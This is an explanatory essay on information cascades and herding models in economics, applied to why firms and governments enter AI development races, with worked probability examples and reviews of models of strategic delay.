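# Information cascades and herding in entry into AI races

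## What is an information cascade, and what counts as entering an AI race?

An information cascade occurs when people or organisations who can see what others chose make the same choice regardless of what their own information suggests. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently in economics, and researchers have since applied it in fields including law, finance and zoology. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because dozens of governments and a handful of very large companies made similar commitments within a few years of one another. They may have copied each other, but they may also have responded to rivals or judged the technology for themselves and reached the same answer.

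A hypothetical example shows how hard these are to tell apart. The board of a software company expects large AI models to cost more than they bring in, after its engineers' trials gave middling results. Within a few months, three rivals commit billions of dollars to data centres and model training. The board then commits billions too.

Perhaps the directors inferred that the rivals knew something they didn't, since companies rarely spend such sums without a reason. The rivals might have had better trial results or firm orders from customers. In that case the board learned from its rivals' choices and now believes what it used to doubt.

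Alternatively, the directors may have still thought the models were a poor investment but feared being left behind if the rivals succeeded. This is defensive entry, which means entering because staying out would hurt the firm if a rival entered. The rivals' spending made the directors more worried about staying out without changing their opinion of the technology. Real executives report something similar. In an IBM survey covered by APMdigest, 64% of chief executives acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that chief executives in the West cited pressure or the fear of falling behind more often than those in the East. They were also less confident that AI would pay off. In the United States 52% were confident, compared with roughly three-quarters in India and Greater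 China. Spending without much confidence is consistent with defensive entry, though regional averages cannot show that the same executives felt both the pressure and the doubt.

Directors and managers also have careers to protect. Reputational herding means copying others to avoid being judged more harshly than them if the choice fails. If AI models flop, a board that invested alongside three rivals will have failed with them, whereas a board that stayed out while its rivals prospered must explain its decision alone. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 900 chief executives in which 80% of those in the United States thought their jobs were at risk if their AI projects failed. That risk gives them a reason to care about their reputations, but reputational herding also requires that they be blamed less when everyone fails together.

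It is also possible that the board copied nobody. All four companies may have read the same news, such as a new model passing a test that experts thought no model would pass for years, and the rivals may have announced first only because their boards met earlier in the month. A common shock is news that reaches many actors at once and leads them to act alike without copying each other.

### Telling the reasons apart

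In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would not have invested without knowing what others did, but does invest once she knows. By this test, the board herded if it would not have committed without knowing about its rivals' spending, all else being equal. If it would have committed anyway, its behavior only looks like herding, and they call this "spurious herding". They warn that it may be impossible to tell herding from spurious herding in real data, because so many things can influence an investment.

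The test only separates copying from responding to a common shock. It cannot show whether the board's motive was inference, fear or cover, because in each case the board would have stayed out without the news about its rivals. Separating these motives takes more specific questions. If the rivals' spending would not have influenced directors who had already seen all the rivals' trial results and order books, the directors were learning from it. If the rivals sold only in markets where the company does not compete, fear of losing customers to them could not be the reason. A sole owner who answers to no shareholders has little need for cover.

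Writers on AI do not always check whether firms that follow one another are treating each other's choices as evidence. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms deciding whether to adopt AI. In the simulation, a financial company starts out cautious, then buys an AI product because it reasons that adoption in the market is very high and that it will fall behind competitors if it waits. The study presents this as "informational cascade pressure", but nothing in the company's stated reasoning treats the other firms' purchases as evidence that the product works. The company is worried about falling behind, and the study's commentary adds a fear of social exclusion. Either motive can lead many firms to adopt AI without learning anything from one another's choices.

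### Signals, beliefs, cascades and herds

A private signal is information about the value of a choice that one actor has and others cannot see. The board's private signal is the engineers' trial results. The social belief is the probability that an observer would assign to a choice being good if they knew only what others had done. An outsider who knew nothing about AI except that three companies had committed billions to it would hold the social belief.

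Suppose that entry is initially as likely to be a good choice as a bad one, and that each company's private signal is right 70% of the time. If each of the three rivals entered because its own signal was favourable, the social belief that entry is a good choice is about 93%. The board's unfavourable signal lowers that to 84%, whereas a favourable one would have raised it to 97%. The board should enter in either case, so the engineers' work makes no difference to the decision.

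The board is in an information cascade, which means that its best choice is the same whatever its private signal says. Its decision is sensible, because it considered its own evidence and found it too weak to change the choice. But observers are worse off, because they can't learn from the board's entry whether its trials went well or badly. Formal models describe the conditions under which a sequence of sensible actors reaches this point.

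*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), distinguishes herds from cascades. In a herd, everyone from some point on makes the same choice, whether or not they ignore their private signals. An actor is in a cascade if it would have made the same choice whatever private signal it received. The terms are easy to confuse, partly because Banerjee used "herd behavior" for much the same thing that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called a cascade.

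A herd can therefore form without a cascade. Suppose a fourth company's engineers might, on rare occasions, find conclusive proof that the models cannot do the job. The company would stay out if they found it, so it is not in a cascade, but usually they find none and the company enters like the others. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that cascades may never arise even in settings where herds must. If private signals can be strong enough to overturn any belief based on others' choices, a mistaken run lasts only until somebody receives such a signal, and the herd that finally settles is on the right choice. An outside observer sees companies doing the same thing in both cases. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to ask their subjects for their beliefs to tell the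 two apart, and nobody has such a record for most boardrooms or cabinets.

A cascade can also lead to the right choice. If the first few actors had accurate signals, everyone who follows them does well. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider a weak signal that is right 55% of the time. The eventual cascade is then wrong with probability 0.434, so it is right a little under 57% of the time. A long line of actors does barely better than one actor deciding alone, because the cascade starts early and later choices add no information.

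A payoff externality occurs when one actor's choice changes the value of another actor's choice. It doesn't require uncertainty, since a rival's entry might take a company's customers even if the board knew exactly what the models could do. Payoff externalities can also discourage entry, since a fourth company in a small market may earn too little to justify entering. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that negative payoff externalities can break up conformity even when cascades occur. A rival's choice draws an actor in when it makes entering more valuable relative to staying out.

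Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, list the usual sources of rational herding as payoff externalities, learning, and managers' protection of their reputations. Much of the evidence on herding comes from investment funds, where Bikhchandani and Sharma treat payoff externalities as unimportant outside special cases such as bank runs. Payoff externalities are hard to set aside for AI developers, who compete for the same customers, chips and engineers, so methods that work for fund managers need some care when applied to AI.

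"Herding" means choosing something because others chose it or are expected to. The term covers learning, defensive entry and reputational copying, so it explains little unless the mechanism is specified.

### When competition is a race

A race is a contest in which being early or ahead matters. Much ordinary competition is not a race, because latecomers can do as well as pioneers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how much a lead is worth to AI developers. In its model, a firm level with its rivals has a share of 0.27. That share rises to 0.46 if the firm moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, and falls to 0.14 if it drops the same distance behind. A firm with an even chance of either outcome would average 0.30, more than it gets by keeping pace. Each firm therefore prefers to jump ahead or drop back, and the contest becomes a preemption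 game, in which players try to move before one another. These figures describe firms that already release models. A newcomer would also have to pay to reach that point.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead to premature deployment, but also that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. When the incentive to learn is stronger than the first-mover advantage, a rival's entry is a reason to wait.

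Whether a race exists is also a separate question from whether people are racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, an essay on Katja Grace's blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes what it is in people's interest to do from what they are doing. Many people hurrying to enter is evidence of how they are behaving, but their incentives have to be examined separately because they may have misread them.

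Firms can be in a real race even when the prize is not worth having. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. An observer would therefore be wrong to take their entry as a sign of confidence in the outcome.

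### Announcing and spending

Declared entry means announcing an AI strategy or ambition while committing few resources. Costly entry means committing large sums, computing power or staff to building AI. The difference matters to anyone trying to learn from what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch built their 1992 model on observed actions partly because actions may be more credible than words. A declaration of entry is closer to words. It reveals little about the announcer's private signal and is easy to copy.

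*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of "AI washing" in China, argues that when the stock market rewards firms for making claims about AI instead of really investing in it, other firms copy this cheaper strategy. This part of the argument relies on earlier research into innovation and investment, so it offers a plausible mechanism more than a measurement. If it is right, AI announcements could spread through an industry even though hardly any companies are building anything.

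A bank that subscribes to a chatbot has adopted AI, but it has not joined a race to build frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that most large listed American companies buy AI as a service, which would explain why their adoption has little connection with their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). The executive surveys by IBM and BCG asked about AI investment in general, so they are better evidence about adopters than about the few companies at the frontier.

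For governments, the equivalent of the announcement is the national strategy. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) analysed the strategies of 25 countries in detail and found that only a minority state explicit ambitions to lead. The strategies consistently emphasise research capacity and computing infrastructure, but also goals such as retraining workers and using AI in public services. A government with such a plan may be preparing to use other countries' technology well. It counts as an entrant only if it has stated an aim to compete or committed money to building AI.

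Governments and companies also face different threats from rivals. A company that stays out may lose sales, and its managers answer to shareholders. A government is more likely to fear military disadvantage or dependence on foreign suppliers, and its ministers answer to voters or a ruling party. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one government's policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Like "herding", the term doesn't specify the mechanism.

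### Why the reason for entry matters

Two trends need explaining. The first is that more than 80 countries issued AI strategies between 2017 and mid-2025, by Radu's count. The second is that a few companies raised their capital expenditure several times over. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $150 billion in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. Some of that money goes on warehouses and offices, but AI accounts for the increase.

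How much an observer can learn from these numbers about the value of AI depends on why the actors moved. If the second and third of the board's rivals had simply copied the first, the three commitments would reflect only one company's assessment. On the earlier figures, the social belief would then fall from 93% to 70%, and the board's own doubts would bring it down to even odds. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a hundred investors, of whom 20 think a market is worth entering and 80 do not. If a few of the optimists decide first, some of the pessimists may revise their views and follow, and most of the hundred may end up investing in something that their pooled judgement would have rejected. Defensive entries can mislead an observer even more, because the entrant may never have had a favourable assessment.

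The reason for entry also affects what would end it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued that cascades are fragile because they rest on little information, so a modest piece of public news can reverse them. Conformity that rests on sanctions or positive payoff externalities instead grows more robust the longer it lasts. A board that entered because it trusted its rivals' judgement might lose interest after one credible report of poor returns, while one that entered defensively could believe the same report and keep spending until its rivals stopped. Evidence about the technology would do little to slow the defensive board, but an agreement that bound its rivals might slow it.

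Even a cascade might unwind slowly. In the 1992 model, each actor chooses once, so news changes only the choices of those who have yet to choose. A company with a half-built data centre cannot reverse its decision cheaply, so news would probably first affect whether other companies enter and how much those already in the race commit next.

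## How can it be rational to copy others and ignore one's own information?

The software company's board had to weigh three rivals' commitments against its own engineers' disappointing trials. How much those commitments should count depends on what the rivals knew and whom they had been watching, so it helps to follow a line of firms from the beginning. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues worked through a similar sequence of decisions, in a case simple enough to solve by hand. They wrote about individuals adopting or rejecting some practice, who here are firms deciding whether to build large AI models.

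Entry costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Each firm decides once, in a fixed order, after seeing whether each earlier firm entered or stayed out. It also has a private signal, such as its engineers' trial results, which is right with probability p, where p is above 1/2. The signals are equally accurate and their errors are independent, and every firm knows these facts about the signals. A firm enters if it thinks the chance that entry is worth 1 is above 1/2, stays out if it thinks the chance is below 1/2, and tosses a coin if it thinks the chance is exactly 1/2.

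### The first three firms

Suppose p is 0.7. The first firm has only its own signal. If the signal is favourable, the firm estimates a 70% chance that entry is good and enters. If the signal is unfavourable, it estimates a 30% chance and stays out. Anyone who sees the firm's choice can therefore infer its signal.

If the first firm enters, the second knows that the first had a favourable signal. If the second firm's signal is also favourable, the chance rises to 84% and it enters. If its signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, the chance returns to 50%, and the second firm tosses its coin. The second firm's entry is therefore weaker evidence than the first's, because it may have entered on a coin toss after an unfavourable signal.

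When the third firm sees two entries, it has to allow for the chance that the second firm entered on a coin toss. If entry is good, the first firm enters with probability 0.7. The second then enters with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a favourable signal plus half of 0.3 for an unfavourable one, so the probability of two entries is 0.7 times 0.85, or 0.595. If entry is bad, the probability of two entries is 0.3 times 0.65, or 0.195. Two entries are about three times as likely when entry is good, so the social belief is 75%.

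An unfavourable signal lowers the third firm's estimate from 75% to 57%. That is still above half, so the firm enters, as it would have with a favourable signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, Ohio State University's lecture notes on the 1992 paper, derives the general formula for the lower estimate, (p+1)/3. This is above 1/2 whenever p is, so the third firm would still enter regardless of its own signal if signals were better. Better signals make its own evidence more convincing, but they also make the two earlier entries more convincing.

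The fourth firm knows that the third would have entered with either signal, so it learns nothing from the third firm's entry. It has the same social belief of 75% and a signal of the same quality, and it enters for the same reason. Every later firm does the same, so a hundred entries in this sequence are no better evidence than two.

This changes the earlier arithmetic for the software company's board. The social belief of 93% is correct only if each of the three rivals followed its own signal. If they decided in turn while watching one another, three entries justify a social belief of only 75%, and the board's own poor results lower it to 57%. The board should still enter, but with much less confidence. To know which figure applies, it would need to know how its rivals decided.

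If the first two firms both stay out, the third stays out too, whatever its trials showed, and nobody ever enters. If one of the first two enters and the other stays out, they must have had opposite signals, which cancel, so the third firm is in the same position as the first. The notes from Ohio State University compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side leads by two.

### How often the line is right

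The chance of a cascade is easiest to work out by taking the firms in pairs. A pair splits, with one firm entering and the other staying out, only if the two have opposite signals and the second firm's coin toss goes against copying. Opposite signals have probability 2p(1−p), and the coin toss halves that to p(1−p). After a split, the next pair is in the same position as the first, so the chance that no cascade has begun after an even number n of firms is [p(1−p)]^(n/2).

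If each firm's signal is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the chance that no cascade has started is 21% after two firms, 4% after four and 0.04% after ten. Cascades take longest to start when signals are barely better than guesses, but even then the chance that none has started after ten firms is below 0.1%.

Suppose entry is good. A pair of firms both enter with probability p(p+1)/2, which is the 0.595 from before, and both stay out with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 0.195. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the long-run chance of a correct cascade is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The sum is 1−p+p², so the chance is p(p+1)/[2(1−p+p²)]. By symmetry, the formula is the same when entry is bad and the correct cascade is to stay out.

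| Accuracy of each signal | One firm deciding alone | A firm late in the line | Majority vote of eleven independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Copying is rational because a late firm does slightly better by copying than it would alone. But if each firm's own information is right 70% of the time, copying improves its accuracy by only about five percentage points, and the gain doesn't grow with the length of the line. Eleven firms that pooled their results and voted would be right 92% of the time. Three would be right 78% of the time, which is still better than firms in an endless line do when they can only watch one another.

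In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar comparison against certainty, which a long enough line of firms would eventually reach if their signals were visible. Watching actions yields less than half of the possible gain at any level of signal accuracy, and less than a fifth when accuracy is 0.7.

The exact percentages depend partly on using a coin flip to break ties. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have a firm follow its own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. Two entries in a row then always reflect two favourable signals, and the chance of a correct cascade becomes p²/[p²+(1−p)²], or 84% when p is 0.7. But late firms still rely on a handful of early signals and do worse than a vote of eleven.

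A little overconfidence has the same effect as the revised rule. The survey describes work by Bernardo and Welch on entrepreneurs who overrate their own information. If the second firm slightly overestimates how reliable its trials are, it acts on them when it would otherwise have tossed a coin. It loses nothing by doing so, and the firms that decide later can infer more about its trial results from its choice.

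The order in which signals happen to arrive also affects the outcome. If the first two firms have favourable signals and the next two have unfavourable ones, a cascade of entry begins. If the same four signals arrive in the opposite order, a cascade of staying out begins. The only difference is whose trials finished first, but a historian who saw only the outcome might look for a deeper reason why the industry embraced the technology.

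### Seeing actions and seeing signals

If firms could see each other's signals as well as their choices, they would act just as they do when they see only choices, until a cascade would have begun. After that, other firms would still see each new trial result, even if the firm that ran the trial followed the majority. A long enough run of unfavourable results would eventually lead all of them to change their choice. When firms see only each other's choices, those results stay private.

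The third firm could fix this by acting on its own signal. Suppose its trials went badly, but it still estimates a 57% chance that entry is good. Entering then has an expected gain of about 0.07 on an outlay of 0.5. If the firm stayed out, and others knew it was following its own signal, every later firm would learn that its trials went badly. But the later firms would get all the benefit, so the third firm has no reason to give up its expected gain.

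Economists call this an information externality because one actor's choice affects how much others can learn, and the actor has no incentive to take that into account. It differs from a payoff externality in that the third firm's choice doesn't change the value of entry for anyone else.

A few firms that ignore the others' choices would therefore be useful to the rest. *How fragile are information cascades?* proves that decision makers who choose in turn can avoid wrong cascades if they occasionally act only on their own information. A firm that did this would sometimes make a worse choice for itself, so the result doesn't explain why a profit-seeking firm would do it.

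Later firms can do worse when the first firm is better informed. Suppose the first firm's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second firm's signal conflicts with the first's, there is no longer a tie, because the first firm's signal is slightly more reliable. The second firm therefore always copies the first, as does everyone after it, and they are all right 71% of the time instead of 75%. If the first firm's signal were slightly worse than the second's, the second would follow its own signal, and later firms would have two signals to learn from.

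Institutions can choose the order in which people speak. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the juniors committed themselves before hearing the people they were most likely to defer to. In business the order tends to be the opposite. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the best-informed have the least to gain from waiting, so it is plausible that they would move first.

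### Banerjee's model and Welch's share offerings

Banerjee introduced similar conclusions with an example about restaurants. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better, and each person also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she relies on the initial belief and goes to A as well. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and goes to A for the same reason. All hundred eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

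In Banerjee's formal model, the options are instead all the points on a line from 0 to 1, and exactly one of them is right. For example, a company might be choosing the setting of a dial on a machine that works at only one setting. Whoever picks the right point earns a reward, and everyone else earns nothing, however close they came. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal points to the right option with probability β. A wrong signal points to a random option. People see which options others chose, but not whether they had a signal.

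Ties are common in this setting, and Banerjee breaks them in ways that minimize copying. Someone with no signal picks option 0 if nobody has yet chosen anything else. Someone indifferent between her own signal and another person's choice follows her signal. Someone indifferent between copying two or more predecessors picks the highest-numbered option they chose.

A first person without a signal chooses 0, so any other first choice shows that the first person had a signal. The second person copies that choice if she has no signal and otherwise follows her own. Suppose the first two people have chosen the same point, other than 0, and the third person's signal points elsewhere. The second person may have copied the first, or she may have had her own signal for that point. With infinitely many points to choose from, two independent signals would practically never coincide unless both were right.

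That possibility is enough to make copying the better choice for the third person. If half of all people have signals and half of all signals are right, the point the first two people chose is one and a half times as likely to be correct as the one her own signal indicates. She therefore ignores her signal and follows them, and so does everybody after her.

The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is (1−α)(1−β)/[1−α(1−β)], which is one in three when α and β are both one half. This happens when the first person with a signal is wrong and someone without a signal copies them before anyone with a correct signal chooses. If people chose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large population would be sure to find the right option.

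People still do better on average when they can copy than when everyone chooses alone. In the half-and-half case, only about a quarter of isolated people would choose correctly. With copying, there is a two-thirds chance that somebody finds the right option early, and in a large population nearly everyone then ends up with it. Banerjee argues that a mixture would do better than either. Suppose the first twenty people had to choose in isolation and everyone else could see their choices. There is about a 98% chance that at least two of the twenty would choose the right option, and because matching choices prove that an option is right, everyone after them could take it. People who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to this rule, even though each of the first twenty would rather have looked. In this sense, Banerjee calls the outcome inefficient when everyone is free to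 copy.

In the binary model everyone has evidence and copying hides what it was, while in Banerjee's model copying also hides whether the follower had any. The all-or-nothing reward also matters, because it makes a compromise between one's own signal and someone else's choice worthless. Banerjee's herds can be corrected, whereas in a binary cascade no private signal can change anyone's choice. If early movers tried several options before the herd formed, a later person whose signal matches one of the neglected options knows that it is right and chooses it.

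A third paper from the same year, *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992), applied the idea to companies that sell shares to the public for the first time and approach investors one after another. Later investors can see whether earlier ones bought, so an offering tends to succeed or fail quickly. Welch's model could also explain why companies might sell new shares for less than they could get. A few early refusals could make the whole offering fail, so even a company that doesn't mind risk in itself may set a low price to rule out failure. The bank selling the shares may prefer to approach separate groups of investors that don't talk to each other.

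Welch played a larger part in this history than the usual pairing of the other two papers suggests. He co-wrote the 1992 paper with Bikhchandani and Hirshleifer, and it includes parts of a draft on sequential sales he had written by September 1989. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit him with showing, for a case with two possible signals, that cascades will start and can often be wrong. They saw their own paper's new contribution as its emphasis on how easily cascades break.

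### Why a cascade is fragile

A cascade contains little evidence. Under suitable conditions, the social belief cannot reflect more than two of the strongest signals that any one actor could have, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call the "Two-Signal Principle". Once the social belief outweighs one such signal, the next actor ignores her own, and later actions add no evidence. In the binary model with the coin toss, two entries are somewhat weaker evidence than two favourable signals, because the second actor may have entered on the toss.

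Suppose a thousand firms have entered, and a research institute then publishes a report that entry is a bad idea. To end the cascade, the report's reliability again has to exceed (p+1)/3. With p at 0.7, that is about 57%, so the report can end the cascade even if it is weaker evidence than a single firm's trials. The threshold would be the same after ten firms or a million, because entries after the second added no information.

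When the cascade ends, the next firm goes back to using its own signal, so it still enters if its trials went well and stays out if they went badly. Its choice then reveals its signal, so later firms can again learn from it, and a new cascade may form toward entering or staying out. The report would have to be about 88% reliable for the next firm to stay out whatever its own trials showed.

The firms could also end the cascade themselves by sharing what they know. Course slides from Jackson State University (2015) illustrate this with students who each see a colour in private and guess in turn. The first two guess blue, and everyone up to the forty-ninth follows. Students 50 and 51 then show the class the colours they saw, both red. The next student now has two blues and two reds to consider, so she goes by the colour she saw herself.

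A better-informed firm can break a cascade by acting against it. Suppose a firm with a signal that is right 80% of the time arrives after the two entries that started the cascade, and its signal is unfavourable. Its estimate falls to 43% and it stays out. If the others know how good its information is, they lower their estimates to 43% as well, and the next firm follows its own signal. But if the firm enters, the others learn that its signal was favourable and raise their estimates to 92%, which makes the cascade much harder to break.

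Dissent by an ordinary firm carries no such weight. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that if someone departs from a cascade without having better information, later actors treat her as if she had followed it. Real observers might take dissent more seriously, since they can seldom be sure how much a dissenter knows. The influence of a single refusal by a large AI company depends on whether others think the company knows something they do not.

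Repeated public news eventually leads everyone to the right choice. In the 1992 model, if signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public news, the thousandth actor is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand actors raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. News that comes before anyone has chosen helps less reliably. A vague early report can act like the slightly better-informed first firm and start a cascade before anyone has revealed a signal.

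Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which signals are right 90% of the time, and after a hundred decisions there is a 10% chance that the value of adopting is redrawn at random. The new value may be the same as the old one, so the right choice changes with a probability of only 5%, but the cascade reverses with a probability of more than 9%. People were never very sure that the original cascade was right, so a small doubt is enough to make them rely on their own signals again, which are sometimes wrong. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, found that if the true value keeps changing at random, cascades can only be temporary, and if it changes unpredictably enough, they never arise. Technologies that improve from month to month may be close to this case, since a rival's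 decision from last year would reveal little about whether to enter now.

The historical cases in the 1992 paper are suggestive at best. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The new corn yielded three times as much as the old, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The sudden reversal is consistent with a broken cascade, but also with each household trying the corn and disliking it, without any copying.

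Tonsil removal is a somewhat better example. Doctors adopted it without support from controlled studies, and in the late 1960s and 1970s they performed it six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Such a large difference is hard to explain by patients' needs. Doctors in each place may have copied a few early colleagues, though differences in training or payment could also explain the gap.

### What the result depends on

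Cascades don't depend on most of the simplifications in the binary example. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that they eventually start with any finite number of possible signals and values, provided that no signal is conclusive and the actors don't end up exactly indifferent. If cascades never started, every choice would keep revealing information, and after enough choices a new firm would be almost certain of the true value of entering. Its own signal would then make no difference to its choice, which means a cascade would have started. Firms also don't need to know the whole history of choices. In the binary example, they only need to know how many more firms have entered than stayed out.

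Other assumptions matter more. The firms decide in a fixed order, so none of them can delay its decision to see what the others do. They can also only enter or stay out. If they could choose how much to spend, the amounts might reveal their signals even when all of them entered.

The third assumption is that private signals have limited strength. Without it, Smith and Sørensen's result rules out a lasting wrong herd. The assumption is hard to check for any real group of actors because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues observe in their survey, no data could distinguish very strong signals that are extremely rare from ones that never occur. The practical difference may be small, because learning that depends on rare signals can be so slow that it seems to have stopped.

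The fourth assumption is that entry is worth the same to every firm. In practice, a cloud provider with spare data centres and a start-up that rents its computers would probably get different value from building a large model. When values differ, other firms' choices are a poorer guide, so cascades start later and are less likely. But a cascade can then also lead a firm for which entry is a bad idea to follow firms for which it was a good one, because the firm cannot tell how much the others stood to gain.

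The models also treat signals as free and independent. But trials cost money, and a firm that expects to enter regardless of the results has no reason to run them. Banerjee thought that charging for signals would make herding worse, since people would try to rely on other people's research. Signals may also not be independent if engineers at different companies test similar AI models on the same public benchmarks. The engineers would then tend to make the same errors, and two entries would be even weaker evidence than they are in the model.

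Finally, the cascade models assume that one firm's entry has no effect on what entry is worth to another. Banerjee relaxed this assumption slightly by giving a larger prize to the first person to find the right option. People then followed their own signals for longer, but they still joined the others once enough had gathered at one option. Rival AI developers affect one another's returns, so the models can describe at most part of their decision to enter.

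## What changes when actors choose when to enter and how much to spend?

In the 1992 models, each firm must decide on its turn. A real board can wait until its next meeting to see what its rivals do. But if the rivals are waiting for the same reason, the board will have no decisions to observe.

Chamley (2004), in *Rational Herds*, compares the problem to that of hungry penguins above water where killer whales may be hunting. Each penguin wants another to dive first. Hunger eventually drives one of them in, and the rest follow or stay put depending on what happens to it. Diving slightly sooner would leave the first penguin almost no worse off and help all the others, but their benefit gives it no reason to hurry.

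### Waiting for a rival to move

Suppose two firms can each enter now, enter one period later, or stay out. Entry costs 0.6 and is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At the start, success and failure are equally likely. Each firm has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Neither firm's entry affects the other's returns. A payoff next period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now.

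A firm with bad news puts the chance of success at 30% and stays out. Even if it sees the other firm enter, its estimate only rises to 50%, which doesn't justify a cost of 0.6. A firm with good news puts the chance at 70%, so it expects to gain 0.1 by entering now.

The firm might gain more by waiting. There is a 58% chance that the other firm also has good news. If the other firm enters, it reveals that news, which raises the waiting firm's estimate to 84% and makes entering worth about 0.245. If a rival with good news were certain to enter at once, waiting would be worth 0.58 × 0.245 × 0.9, or about 0.128. That is more than the 0.1 from entering now, so the firm would wait.

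But the rival can make the same calculation. If both were certain to wait, neither would learn anything, and each would do better to take its 0.1 now than a period later. The only plan both firms can follow without either wanting to deviate is to enter at once with some probability λ after good news. That probability must make entering and waiting equally attractive, so 0.1 = 0.9 × 0.142λ, where 0.142 is 0.58 × 0.245, and λ is about 0.78.

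If one firm enters, a waiting firm with good news follows it. If neither enters, each firm with good news suspects that the other had bad news. Its estimate falls from 70% to 58%, just below the cost of entry, so it never enters.

When both firms receive good signals, both enter at once 61% of the time, and one enters and the other follows 34% of the time. In the remaining 4.7% of cases, both wait, each takes the other's inaction as a bad sign, and neither ever enters. If they had shared their signals, they would have put the chance of success at 84%.

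This example simplifies one in Ohio State University's lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994). In the original model, a random number of actors receive an opportunity to invest. The more of them there are, the better the investment is likely to be, so receiving the opportunity is itself good news. Nobody knows how many others have the opportunity until those others invest. If the actors are pessimistic enough, none of them invests and nobody learns anything more. If they are optimistic enough, they all invest at once. In between, they randomise, as the two firms do.

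According to the notes, the actors gain nothing on average from being able to watch one another, because the loss from delay cancels the benefit of learning. In the two-firm example, a firm with good news has an expected payoff of 0.1 whether it enters or waits, the same as if it couldn't see the other firm.

Faster reactions make the problem worse. If the firms could respond to each other almost immediately, waiting would barely reduce the payoff, λ would fall to about 0.70, and two firms with good news would both stay out nearly 9% of the time. If waiting reduced the payoff by more than about 30%, every firm with good news would enter at once. Chamley and Gale proved more generally that with very short periods, the game ends quickly and investment can collapse even though it would have been profitable, and that this kind of herding disappears with longer periods.

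More actors don't solve the problem either, because beyond some point each additional actor only adds to the number waiting. In a very large group, investment starts slowly and then either surges or collapses. Once even a small fraction of the group has invested, the rest can work out how common the opportunity is and act on nearly complete information. If the actors are also patient, they almost never make a bad investment, but they may still miss a good one.

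This bias towards doing too little depends on the model's assumptions. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a later model by Chamley in which everyone can invest and each actor has a direct signal of the investment's value. In that model the bias disappears, and the same situation can have several equilibria, which differ in how confident actors must be before they invest.

Firms could also avoid much of the waste if they knew who should go first. If one of the two firms decided at once and the other waited, the first would still expect 0.1 after good news and the second would expect 0.128. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) studies arrangements like this, in which a small group decides in each period while everyone else waits. In one example, a thousand players know that only five are deciding in the first period. If five invest, that is very good news, and the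 inaction of the other 995 is uninformative. An observer who didn't know the size of the deciding group might conclude that almost everyone had rejected the investment.

In the least efficient of Wang's equilibria, sufficiently patient players decide one at a time until a herd starts, much like the line of firms in the 1992 model. The fixed order in that model is therefore less artificial than it looks. In the most efficient equilibrium, herds of investment disappear.

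### Who moves first, and who gives up first

In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997), firms differ in the quality of their information, and each knows only the quality of its own. The best-informed firm has the least to learn from the others, so it acts first. *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* (Nica, 2011) explains that the others infer from this that it has the best information and immediately copy it. The firms therefore all act in quick succession after a period of waiting, and they all rely on one firm's signal.

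Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, found a gap in this argument and showed that a cascade occurs in Zhang's setting only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The delay still occurs after this correction, so the quiet period is a safer prediction than the rush.

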